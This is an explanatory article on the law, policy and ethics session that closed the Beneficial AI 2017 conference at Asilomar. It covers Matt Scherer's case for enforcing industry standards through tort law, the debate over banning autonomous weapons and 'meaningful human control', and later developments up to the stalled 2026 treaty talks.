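# The law, policy and ethics session at the Beneficial AI 2017 conference, Asilomar

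## What was the session, who took part, and what record of it survives?

The law, policy and ethics session closed Beneficial AI 2017, an invitation-only conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California. The session filled the last morning, Sunday 8 January, with two talks and three panel discussions on how law, treaties and ethics could keep pace with artificial intelligence. People remember the conference mainly for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on AI research, ethics and long-term issues that attendees debated there and that thousands of people have since signed.

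The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from very large-scale harm. Its founders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. FLI held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. According to the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), two open letters followed, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The 2017 conference at Asilomar was the sequel to the San Juan meeting. In February 1975, about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, had spent four days at Asilomar working out safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from one organism into another. According to Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), the 1975 meeting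 became shorthand for scientists who regulate themselves responsibly.

### Where it fell in the programme

Conn (2017) published the full programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* four days after the conference ended. Friday morning reviewed progress since Puerto Rico in AI, economics and law, and Friday afternoon covered automation, jobs and income. Saturday morning covered whether and when human-level AI will come, and how to make it robust. Saturday afternoon covered superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the panellists, and a banquet followed. The law session ran from nine to noon on Sunday, followed by lunch and departure at one o'clock.

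Friday and Saturday each had two hours of small-group discussion after lunch. Sunday had none, so lunch was the only time in the programme for the computer scientists to discuss what the lawyers had told them.

Law did come up earlier in the week, though. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke in Friday's opening session. Before the conference, FLI held a two-day workshop for its grant recipients, and Heather Roff-Perkins and Wendell Wallach gave talks on governance and ethics on the second afternoon. All three appeared again on Sunday.

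The Puerto Rico conference had also ended with a morning on law. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) began with liability. The organisers wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, carmakers could expect 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. They also asked who should be liable when an autonomous system goes wrong, and touched on criminal uses of AI and on military and financial systems.

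Two years later the organisers asked more broadly how to update "legal systems, international treaties and algorithms" to make them fairer, more ethical and more efficient, and to keep up with AI. A country's legal system consists of its statutes, agencies and courts, which decide, for instance, who pays when a driverless car hits somebody. Treaties bind states to one another, and autonomous weapons were the obvious subject for one. Algorithms differ from the other two because no parliament or court writes them. Updating them is engineering work, which means changing how a program reaches its decisions or making those decisions possible to explain. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, an attendee's post on the blog Slate Star Codex the following month, describes the opacity of machine learning as a recurring theme of the conference. Its example is a prisoner who asks why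 he did not get parole and learns that nobody can find out, even in principle.

### Who spoke

Seventeen people took part in the session. Matt Scherer and Roff-Perkins each gave a talk and then sat on a panel, and the other fifteen only sat on panels.

| Speaker | Affiliation or post, January 2017 | Part in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Scherer | Attorney, Buchanan Angeli Altschul & Sullivan | Talk; AI & Law |
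| Heather Roff-Perkins | University of Oxford | Talk; Policy & Governance |
| Martin Rees | University of Cambridge; co-founder, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Policy & Governance |
| Jason Matheny | Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | Policy & Governance |
| Steve Goose | Human Rights Watch | Policy & Governance |
| Irakli Beridze | United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) | Policy & Governance |
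| Rao Kambhampati | Arizona State University; Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Policy & Governance |
| Anthony Romero | Executive director, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | Policy & Governance |
| Kate Crawford | Microsoft; MIT | AI & Law |
| Ryan Calo | University of Washington | AI & Law |
| Kent Walker | Google | AI & Law |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | AI & Law |
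| Kay Firth-Butterfield | Executive director, AI-Austin; adjunct professor of law, University of Texas at Austin; IEEE | AI & Ethics |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale University | AI & Ethics |
| Francesca Rossi | Research scientist, IBM; professor of computer science, University of Padova (on leave) | AI & Ethics |
| Huw Price | University of Cambridge; Centre for the Future of Intelligence; co-founder, CSER | AI & Ethics |
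| Margaret Boden | University of Sussex | AI & Ethics |

Most of these affiliations follow Conn's programme. The fuller descriptions of Firth-Butterfield's and Rossi's posts come from the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), and the name of Scherer's firm comes from the title slide of the talk. Roff-Perkins was either moving between universities or working at two of them. The institute listed Roff-Perkins at Denver for the 2015 conference, at Oxford and Arizona State for the workshop, and at Oxford alone for the Sunday talk.

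The first panel included people from IARPA, UNICRI, Human Rights Watch and the ACLU. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, was the only part of a national government on the list. UNICRI is a United Nations institute. Human Rights Watch investigates abuses around the world and campaigns for limits on weapons, while the ACLU defends civil liberties in the United States, largely by going to court. Companies were represented only on the other two panels: Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on law, and IBM on ethics. The ethics panel also included Firth-Butterfield of IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which was then drafting ethical standards for AI. Scherer's slides cite OpenAI as one sign of the industry's early interest in safety, and Scherer shared a panel with OpenAI's Altman later that morning.

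FLI's 2015 lists show that at least seven of the seventeen panelists had been in Puerto Rico: Wallach, Rossi, Price and Boden from the ethics panel, Calo and Walker (then Google's general counsel) from the law panel, and Roff-Perkins from the policy panel. The other ten are missing from those lists. They are the remaining six members of the policy panel, including the four from IARPA, UNICRI, Human Rights Watch and the ACLU, along with Scherer, Crawford and Altman from the law panel and Firth-Butterfield from the ethics panel.

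The list includes nobody from a court or a regulatory agency, although the session was about statutes and treaties. Its one member of a parliament, Rees, who sat in the British House of Lords, appears under a university affiliation. The list also includes nobody from a Chinese or Russian institution, and a treaty on military AI would not be worth much without those two countries. The whole conference had the same gap. The attendees were mostly American and European, as Slate Star Codex noted, and they realised while there that they lacked the kind of contacts with Chinese and Russian AI researchers that they had with researchers at home.

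The size of Sunday's audience is uncertain. For the conference as a whole, Conn's caption to the group photograph and list of people missing from it cover 157 people, one of them identified only by a question mark. The true figure was a little higher, because Hassabis and Kambhampati were on the programme but are in neither list. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, but FLI's own lists rule that out, and it may well be a slip for "over 100". The photograph was taken on Friday morning, so it does not show who stayed for the last session. Thirteen of the seventeen speakers are in it, and FLI listed Romero, Altman and Matheny among those missing. CSER (2017) separately confirms that two of the speakers took part in the conference, as it reported that all three of its founders, Rees, Price and Tallinn, gave talks or appeared on panels.

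### The recordings and the confidentiality policy

FLI wanted people to speak freely, so it limited what could be shared. In Puerto Rico the organisers had admitted no media and had invoked the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter and required the speaker's permission to share any talk or statement. For Asilomar the organisers jokingly called their policy a "FrieNDA", a friendly non-disclosure agreement, and posted slides and video only where the speaker approved. Conn expected at the time that almost all of the material would be posted.

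The policy also applied to the audience. According to Slate Star Codex, it discouraged blow-by-blow accounts of who said what, so that nobody had to worry about how others would report their words. The blog's post accordingly gives ten general impressions of the conference, including one about the lawyers and political scientists, but does not link any of them to the Sunday session or to a named member of its panels.

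For this session, Conn's programme links to slides and a video of Scherer's talk and to a video of each of the three panels. It links to neither for Roff-Perkins's talk, so Blue and Hogan are mistaken when they write that all the conference talks are publicly available. Conn gives no reason for the omission. Roff-Perkins seems unlikely to have objected to publicity in general, because FLI posted the policy panel video, in which Roff-Perkins appears, and the slides from a workshop talk Roff-Perkins gave three days earlier.

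The videos came out over several weeks. Scherer's was one of the first five that the Future of Life Institute featured in its newsletter of 2 February 2017. The other four showed Bostrom, Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the superintelligence panel. *BAI Videos* (Conn, 2017), a page for the whole collection, followed on 21 February.

The law panel's video is titled "AI and Law". What appears to be a copy of the same recording, posted on a third-party video site as *ai and law*, runs for 29 minutes and 53 seconds. That is about six minutes for each of the five panellists, less any time taken by a moderator or questions. If the policy panel was about as long, its seven members had a little over four minutes each. Half-hour panels would fit the schedule, since three of them and two talks of about 20 minutes, the length FLI had described as typical in 2015, would take a bit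 more than two hours and leave time for questions and a break. In four to six minutes, a speaker can state a position and answer one or two others, but can hardly develop an argument. Calo, a member of the law panel, had about four times as long for his Friday talk, which the same site lists at 24 minutes and 33 seconds.

FLI's programme links to no transcript of any of the panels. The written record does not show what any panellist argued on Sunday morning, who moderated, what the audience asked or whether anyone changed their mind. It also does not show what Roff-Perkins said in the talk. Several of the speakers set out their views elsewhere within weeks. FLI interviewed Firth-Butterfield and Rossi about the principles, and Scherer appeared on the FLI podcast *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2017. These sources are good evidence of what the speakers thought in early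 2017, but weaker evidence of what they chose to raise in a few minutes on a panel.

Scherer's slides are the fullest written record of the session. *Public Risk Management for A.I* (Scherer, 2017) has about fifteen slides, dated 8 January 2017, and argues that courts could turn the AI industry's own written standards into binding law. The slides are bullet-point notes for a talk and often leave out the steps between points. Scherer used a second deck with almost the same title, *Public Risk Management for AI* (Scherer, 2018), at a conference on financial markets at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in May 2018, after moving to the law firm Littler. It gives more background to the argument, describing how law worked before industrialisation, when legislatures met infrequently and there were no specialised agencies. The audience at Asilomar did not see this second deck.

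## What did Matt Scherer argue about managing the risks of AI?

Scherer argued that the legal tools of the industrial age would not work well for AI, and that the best hope was for the industry to write good standards and for courts to hold companies to them. Conn (2016) reports in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* that public warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak first drew Scherer to the subject. His talk reached a rather different conclusion from his long article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), which the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology published the spring before the conference.

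### Public risks and the methods for managing them

Scherer began with the idea of a "public risk", a possible source of harm that is mass-produced or widely distributed and that the people exposed to it cannot control. People downwind of a factory, for example, cannot refuse to breathe the air. His examples were nuclear technology, environmental threats, mass-produced consumer goods, mechanised transport and autonomous systems. The lawyer Peter Huber coined the term in 1985, and his definition also required the danger to be largely outside the victim's understanding. Scherer's slide omits this condition, though it would suit AI well.

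Scherer argued that people created hardly any risks of this kind before industrialisation, and that the institutions of the time could not cope with them when they arrived. Industrial societies came to rely on the methods in his grid. The formal methods work through the state. Preemptive methods apply before anyone gets hurt, and reactive ones apply afterwards.

| | Preemptive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
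| **Formal** | Statutes, rules made by government agencies, subsidies | Common law |
| **Informal** | Standards that an industry writes for itself | Customers' choices in a free market |

Common law develops from court decisions in individual disputes. Consumer choice counts as reactive because customers mostly stop buying a product only after it has done harm, as Scherer explained in his 2018 talk in Atlanta, also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. At Asilomar, he asked whether any of these methods could manage AI.

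### Why he expected them to fall short

Legal systems give rights and responsibilities to legal persons, which include corporations but not machines. Scherer said in Atlanta that even with corporations, the law assumes that a human being makes the decisions that matter. The Future of Life Institute's March 2017 podcast discussed an example of this problem, software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend and that reportedly overestimated the threat from black defendants and underestimated it from white ones. A defendant could appeal against the sentence, but Scherer saw no clear way to hold the software's designers accountable.

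Regulators may also fail to notice risky work, a problem Scherer called "discreetness". A nuclear plant is hard to hide, but a programmer can work on AI in a garage or a dormitory. He used "discreteness" for risks that arise when components interact whose makers worked at different times and places without coordinating. "Diffuseness" means that designers, manufacturers and operators may live under different governments, so no single authority can reach them all. The 2016 article illustrates this with scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code to which users had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. On one day that month, nineteen changes came from people in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, and from others who gave no location.

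His last worry about formal regulation was opacity, meaning that regulators may be unable to discover or understand what makes a system dangerous. According to the article, a car has about 30,000 parts, and mechanics and parts makers know how they fit together. But much AI software is proprietary, and outsiders may not be able to work out what it does.

Scherer's own work answers several of these difficulties. Courts have long divided blame among the makers of a car's components. A legislature could make companies publish their code. Scherer also predicted in the article that large, visible companies would do most of the advanced work, and by 2018 he was pointing out that the five biggest American technology companies had more combined revenue than Argentina's GDP. Regulators have experience with big companies. As for opacity, doctors used the smallpox vaccine before anyone knew what a virus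 was, and drug regulators still approve medicines that nobody fully understands if they pass rigorous tests. Diffuseness is harder to answer, because a company can move its AI work abroad when the rules at home become too strict.

Scherer's slides were just as critical of the informal methods. Producers know more about a product's dangers than buyers do, especially when the technology is new, and regulatory agencies arose because the market failed to control industrial risks. Insurers find it hard to estimate the risks of a new technology and to cover harm on a very large scale. When an industry regulates itself, it decides how much risk the public should bear, which Scherer compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Companies that dislike the rules can leave or never join. He said the usual result is either weak standards that achieve little or strong standards that nobody enforces.

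### Why AI might be different

He still saw some reasons for optimism. Leading companies were acting before any disaster had forced them to, and he cited OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, non-profits and research centres. AI researchers had welcomed lawyers, ethicists and policy experts to help write standards, which ought to bring the standards closer to the public interest. People in the field were also beginning to agree on goals. In the March podcast he added that he had no great faith in corporations, but he thought the big AI companies were keener on transparency than governments were, a reversal of the pattern of recent decades.

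This is weak evidence because it describes attitudes in early 2017, when companies gave up little by making promises, and a company with goodwill can still withdraw once a rule becomes expensive. Scherer's stronger point was that the common law could amplify the standards.

Under tort law, people and companies must take reasonable care not to harm others. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to do this and that the failure caused the injury. For a new kind of machine, nobody has yet spelled out what reasonable care involves. Scherer proposed on his slide that once an industry has reached a "true industry consensus" and written it down, courts can adopt the written standard as part of the duty of care. The standard then "effectively" becomes law without a vote in any legislature. Wallach, Gomes and colleagues describe the same route in *Control and Responsible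 Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*. Following a recognised private standard partly protects a company in court, while ignoring one strengthens the injured person's case.

This partly solves the problem of companies leaving a standards body, because they remain subject to tort law.

### An invented case, and a real one

Suppose a trade body requires every warehouse robot to keep a time-stamped log of what its sensors detect, what commands it receives and how it moves. Most manufacturers comply, but one company never joined the trade body, and its robots keep no logs. Over the winter, its robots lurch without warning at three customers' warehouses. Nobody is hurt, but without logs the engineers cannot find the fault. In the spring, another of the company's robots lurches and breaks a worker's arm.

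The worker sues. An expert witness tells the jury that most of the industry follows the standard, and that logs from the winter would have exposed the fault in time. The company replies that it never agreed to the standard, but its duty of care does not depend on its agreement. The jury finds the company negligent. An appeal court upholds the verdict and treats the standard as a fair measure of reasonable care. After their lawyers read the opinion, the remaining manufacturers start fitting loggers.

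Without the three incidents in the winter, the company could argue that the missing logger did not cause the broken arm, because a logger only records accidents and does not prevent them. Scherer's mechanism therefore works better for a standard that directly prevents injuries, such as one for emergency stops, than for a standard on transparency, which was the sample he showed at Asilomar.

American courts had also decided long before how much weight to give an industry's common practice. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. A prudent master who heard the weather broadcasts would have taken shelter, but the only radios on board belonged to the masters and did not work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the appeals judge Learned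 Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. Hand reasoned that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence, but a whole industry can lag behind, and "Courts must in the end say what is required".

The rule helps when a standard is weak. If the trade body in the invented case had asked only for a user manual, the worker could still have argued that any careful manufacturer would fit a logger. The rule may also help when a standard is strong but few companies follow it, because one company's practice was enough for Hand to call the others too slack. But a standard that nobody follows would hardly be Scherer's "true industry consensus", and a court could give it little weight.

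The case also shows that "effectively become law" is too strong. A standard is evidence of reasonable care, and a court may require more care or less. Hand was reviewing a judge's decision, but juries decide most American tort trials, and one jury's verdict does not bind the next. A standard begins to work like a rule only when appeal courts repeatedly approve it.

Enforcement remains a problem too, because victims must be able to afford a lawsuit and prove what caused the harm. Wallach and colleagues suggest some ways around this. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company for deceiving its customers if it breaks a public promise to follow a code. Governments and large companies can refuse to buy products that do not meet a standard. Insurers can require safety programmes before offering cover, as they increasingly do with companies that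 handle nanomaterials. Insurance may therefore be more useful than Scherer suggested in his slides.

### What the talk kept from the 2016 article

Scherer's article had proposed something much more ambitious, an Artificial Intelligence Development Act. The act would create an agency of AI specialists to test systems and certify them as safe. A company seeking a certificate would have to hand over its complete source code and its test results. The agency could not ban an uncertified system, but certification would determine who paid when something went wrong:

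- **Certified systems:** a victim would have to prove negligence. If the companies responsible could not pay, the victim could claim from a fund that the agency ran.
- **Uncertified systems:** the companies would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay even if they had taken every care. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies that developed, distributed, sold or operated the system.

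In his talk, Scherer kept the article's diagnosis, including the four problems of discreetness, discreteness, diffuseness and opacity, and its preference for liability over bans. He left out the agency, the certificates, the fund and strict liability. His closing slide suggests he did so because he saw a rare chance to "shape policy without going to a government for approval".

The slides also omit the article's several pages on the particular weaknesses of common law, although common law has its own place in the grid. Scherer argued in the article that courts act only after harm has occurred and tend to judge new dangers more harshly than familiar ones. Lawyers pick the cases that pay best, which need not involve the most dangerous systems, and can find an expert to testify to almost anything. The rules in one jurisdiction may take years to become clear, and courts elsewhere need not follow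 them. He concluded that the tort system was "particularly unsuited" to controlling liability in rapidly changing industries.

Written standards would ease some of these problems. They can be set before anyone is hurt, and they give a jury firmer guidance than the testimony of rival experts. They would not make the courts any faster. They also don't settle what happens when a system learns to do something its designers could not have foreseen, a question raised in the article but omitted from the slides. A court might decide that what the system learned after its sale broke the chain of responsibility, which could leave the victim without compensation.

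In the Atlanta talk, Scherer shifted his emphasis again. He dropped the slides praising industry standards and added one on the failings of courts. He still thought self-regulation might hold more promise for AI than for other industries, but he returned to certification, which he offered as a way to start a conversation. He also added an idea for crowdsourced regulation, taken from the European Union's rules on chemicals, in which companies would disclose enough about their systems for users, competitors and the public to spot and report dangers.

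His discussant, Greg Scopino, worked at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, and spoke in a personal capacity. He also favoured tort law but doubted that certification was practical. When the commission proposed a repository for the source code of trading algorithms, the industry reacted almost angrily. Scopino cited the law professor Yesha Yadav's argument that in a complex financial system people can behave reasonably and still cause enormous harm. That is a serious objection to the Asilomar proposal, because a company that has met its duty of care owes nothing in negligence, however large the damage. Strict liability would cover such a case, but probably only a legislature could impose it across the industry.

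### What became of his examples

The main example in Scherer's slides was the work of IEEE, which had published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guide to ethics in autonomous systems, in December 2016. He urged the audience to comment on the draft while they could. One of IEEE's planned standards would make autonomous systems transparent to users, regulators, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public. Scherer warned that this transparency could expose trade secrets or give criminals a blueprint.

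IEEE published the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on 4 March 2022, and it is free to read, according to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *IEEE P7001* that the draft set up to five levels of transparency for each of five groups of people. For accident investigators, level 1 required a recording of the robot's surroundings, level 2 a log like the one in the invented case, and level 4 a log of the robot's reasons for its high-level decisions.

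However, the draft set a very low threshold for compliance. A system complied if it reached level 1 for just one group, and for users level 1 meant a manual. A manufacturer could therefore comply without fitting any recorder, which is close to the weak standard Scherer had feared. Winfield and colleagues wrote that a claim of compliance alone would mislead, so a manufacturer should report the level it reaches for each group.

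There are some signs that the standard is being used. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a robot with transparency features designed around it. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* includes expert advisers in litigation among the people the standard should help, but cites no lawsuit in which the standard has played a part.

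Scherer also mentioned governance coordinating committees, an idea of Wendell Wallach and the law professor Gary Marchant. A committee would track what governments, companies and non-profits were doing about a technology, point out gaps and bring the parties together, coordinating their work without doing it itself. Wallach and colleagues reported in 2018 that no country had set one up. Wallach's related project to build global infrastructure for AI governance grew into the International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI). ICGAI says it planned a large meeting in Prague for April 2020, cancelled it six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic and held online events in 2021 instead.

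The United Nations has since taken up part of the committees' role. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to be a stable forum for coordinating such work, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*. But coordination is still patchy. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) discuss several separate international summits from a single summer.

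The Partnership on AI was promoting best practices by 2018, according to Wallach and colleagues. A lawyer could cite such guidance in court, but it would probably carry less weight than a standard with testable requirements.

### Standards and liability in late 2026

Legislatures have acted on AI since 2017, but slowly. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

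By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, which *Transformer* described that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That answers Scherer's first difficulty, that a machine cannot be legally responsible. The draft is closer to his 2016 article than to his Asilomar talk, because Congress would decide who pays and government evaluators would work inside the companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until Congress passes such a law, Americans harmed by an AI system will depend largely on state law and on what judges and juries consider reasonable care.

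## What did the other speakers bring on treaties, law and ethics?

Scherer's plan depends on lawsuits, and people injured in a war usually cannot sue. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies liability for autonomous systems, contrasted car accidents with war five weeks before the conference, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He said that if self-driving cars start running people over, victims will sue the manufacturers and the cars will get safer, but that victims of bombs and missiles have no such remedy in international law. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who sat on Sunday's policy panel, wanted a treaty instead.

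The written versions of the speakers' arguments come from outside the session, though attendees' accounts add a little. According to Slate Star Codex, many of the lawyers and political scientists at the conference concentrated on autonomous weapons, and some worried about a race between AI developers. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin, a philosopher who attended, named Anthony Romero of the ACLU as a favourite speaker but did not mention what Romero argued.

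### Policy and governance: the case for a ban

Goose directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 50 organisations. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 speech to AI researchers in Texas, he called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. He also asked the association (AAAI) to oppose the weapons publicly. Two years later he shared the panel at Asilomar with Rao Kambhampati, whom the programme listed under AAAI.

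Goose thought the moral objection was perhaps the most powerful. Machines lack the compassion that restrains people from killing. His legal objections concerned two rules of war, that soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and that they must not attack when the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), published the month before Asilomar, goes into more detail. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, can require judging intentions from a tone of voice or a movement. Weighing harm against gain depends on conditions at the moment of the attack, which the commander who released the weapon may not have foreseen.

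It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for a robot's mistake. A war crime usually requires intent, which a machine lacks. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them, but a malfunctioning robot has not committed a crime in that sense. Immunity protects the government from victims' lawsuits, and it also protects American manufacturers if they build a weapon to the military's specifications and do not mislead the military. A no-fault fund could compensate victims, but it would not hold anyone responsible.

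Goose also feared an arms race. Once one country had the weapons, others would feel they had to follow, and governments might go to war more readily if their own soldiers were not at risk.

The main objection to a ban is that autonomous weapons might eventually spare civilians. Human Rights Watch quotes critics who would not sacrifice "reduced battlefield harm" just to keep a human accountable. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban would not work and that the existing laws of war could regulate the weapons adequately. Other critics would allow the weapons only where few civilians are present, such as under the sea or in a desert.

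Human Rights Watch has a good reply to the proposal for limited use. Defenders of cluster munitions also talked about isolated targets in empty deserts, and armies then used the weapons in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Its reply to the main objection is weaker. It considered it "not credible" to assume that engineers would ever replicate human judgement of who is a lawful target, but that is a prediction about the technology. Goose conceded that nobody could prove the point either way, and relied on the precautionary principle, which requires whoever wants to take a risk to show that it is safe. But if machines did turn out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban would lead to deaths too. The worry about an arms race would remain even then, because it does not depend on the machines making mistakes.

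Goose's best precedent was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies used the weapons. The United States opposed the ban at first, but governments came to see that their forces would be better off if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did. The comparison is imperfect because a blinding laser is a distinct device, whereas autonomy can be added gradually to weapons that armies already own.

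### Heather Roff-Perkins on autonomy and human control

Roff-Perkins, who published as Heather Roff, had spent the previous year documenting those upgrades. The closest thing to a record of her Sunday talk is her set of workshop slides from 5 January, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017). Richard Moyes was managing director of Article 36, a London organisation that works on weapons policy. FLI recommended a grant of $136,918 for Roff and Moyes's project, according to *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016).

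Roff had noticed that diplomats kept discussing the same two or three weapons. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for better data. She catalogued 256 systems made by the largest manufacturers in the top five arms-exporting countries. Most were already in service, and more than half were American or Russian.

She scored each system on fifteen capabilities, nearly all of them with a yes or a no. Can it navigate? Can it rank targets? Can it change its own goals? She then combined the scores into three indices:

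- **Self-mobility:** how well the system moves around on its own.
- **Self-direction:** how well it finds, identifies and ranks targets.
- **Self-determination:** whether it can plan, learn, revise its goals or decide to engage a target.

Each index is a weighted sum with a maximum of 1. Self-mobility has four components: mobility, navigation, homing and persistence. With equal weights, a missile with all but persistence would score 0.75 on self-mobility, but it could still score zero on self-determination. Many of the weapons were decades old, and their makers had replaced components one at a time. A treaty that bans "autonomous weapons" would therefore have to specify which upgrade makes a weapon autonomous.

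Roff also disliked the popular demand to keep a "human in the loop". In the FLI podcast she mentioned what the British defence ministry calls the empty hangar problem. Nobody will open a hangar and discover that the aeroplane has decided to go to war. People will always decide to use these systems, so the question is how big the loop is. It might cover the few seconds between pulling a trigger and hitting a target, or the whole process by which NATO officers choose and vet targets. She preferred to ask what task the commander hands over, how broad it is, and how much the commander knows beforehand. With more time and distance between the weapon's release and the strike, more can change on the ground, and the commander can more easily say that nobody intended the result.

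Diplomats had begun to use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they wanted to preserve. Roff and Moyes (2016) derived the idea from two premises in a briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. According to *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017), Roff wanted to define this control separately for tactics, operations and strategy.

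*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (Article 36, 2016) summarises a December 2016 paper by Roff. She concluded that if the laws of war require human beings to make the important judgements, commanders must be able to foresee what a weapon is likely to do. This seriously limits how they may use autonomous weapons, and it rules out weapons that can learn. Her argument is stronger than the claim that machines will never recognise a civilian, because it applies even to a very capable machine if its commander cannot predict what it will do.

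### The treaty talks after November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its members had discussed autonomous weapons informally since 2014. In December 2016, weeks before Asilomar, they agreed to hold official meetings. Lin described this agreement as slow but real progress.

Nearly ten years later, states are still discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute reported that ministers at a New York forum it co-sponsored in September 2026 called for treaty negotiations to begin at the CCW's review conference in November. The conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says that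 more than 100 of 128 states wanted new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year.

But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. As the title indicates, Løvold also blames the United States. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

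Goose had told the researchers in Texas that there would be a binding ban, and also that it would soon be too late for one. The second prediction has held up better so far. James reports in *5th Annual Governance of Emerging Technologies Conference* that in May 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said no country's defence yet relied on autonomous weapons. Russell worried that regulation always arrives after vested interests have formed. Løvold reports that by November 2026 the director of Stop Killer Robots was saying that armies were already deploying the technology on the battlefield. A treaty would now require those armies to give up weapons they already use.

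The states that want a ban could write one without Russia, as other groups of states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Goose believed a ban stigmatises a weapon even among countries that have not joined it. That stigma would restrain an army less if it already relies on the weapon, and it would do little to reassure Russia's neighbours.

### AI and law: Calo and Crawford on the systems already in use

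Ryan Calo, who spoke on Friday and again on the law panel, was more concerned with police software, cameras and driverless cars. His fullest statement from that year is *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017), a law review essay published after the conference.

The session's organisers had asked how law could keep pace with AI. Calo thought the usual complaint that law is too slow was misguided. Some statutes do go out of date, but the Federal Trade Commission has policed "unfair and deceptive" practices across successive technologies because the standard hardly depends on technology. In May 2017, at the conference James describes, Kambhampati took the more common view that law was playing catch-up, and gave the example of software that generates a new contract for every interaction. Calo thought the real problem was a lack of expertise. A government without its own experts must trust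 what companies tell it or do nothing, so he suggested advisory bodies, technical staff in every branch of government, or even a federal robotics commission.

Calo sorted the policy questions into five areas, of which fairness was the most developed. His examples included software that courts use to predict reoffending and a camera that wrongly warned that a Taiwanese-American blogger was blinking. Sometimes engineers can make such a system more transparent or less biased only by making it less accurate. Calo pointed out that accuracy is also part of fairness, since nobody would accept a sentence decided by rolling a die, even though a die is transparent and unbiased.

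He noted that people agreed on "meaningful human control" over the use of force but disagreed about what it requires. They differed on whether monitoring the weapon is enough or a person must choose the target, and on whether the same rules apply to purely defensive systems. He also cited the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who warned that armies might put a soldier in the loop just to take the blame.

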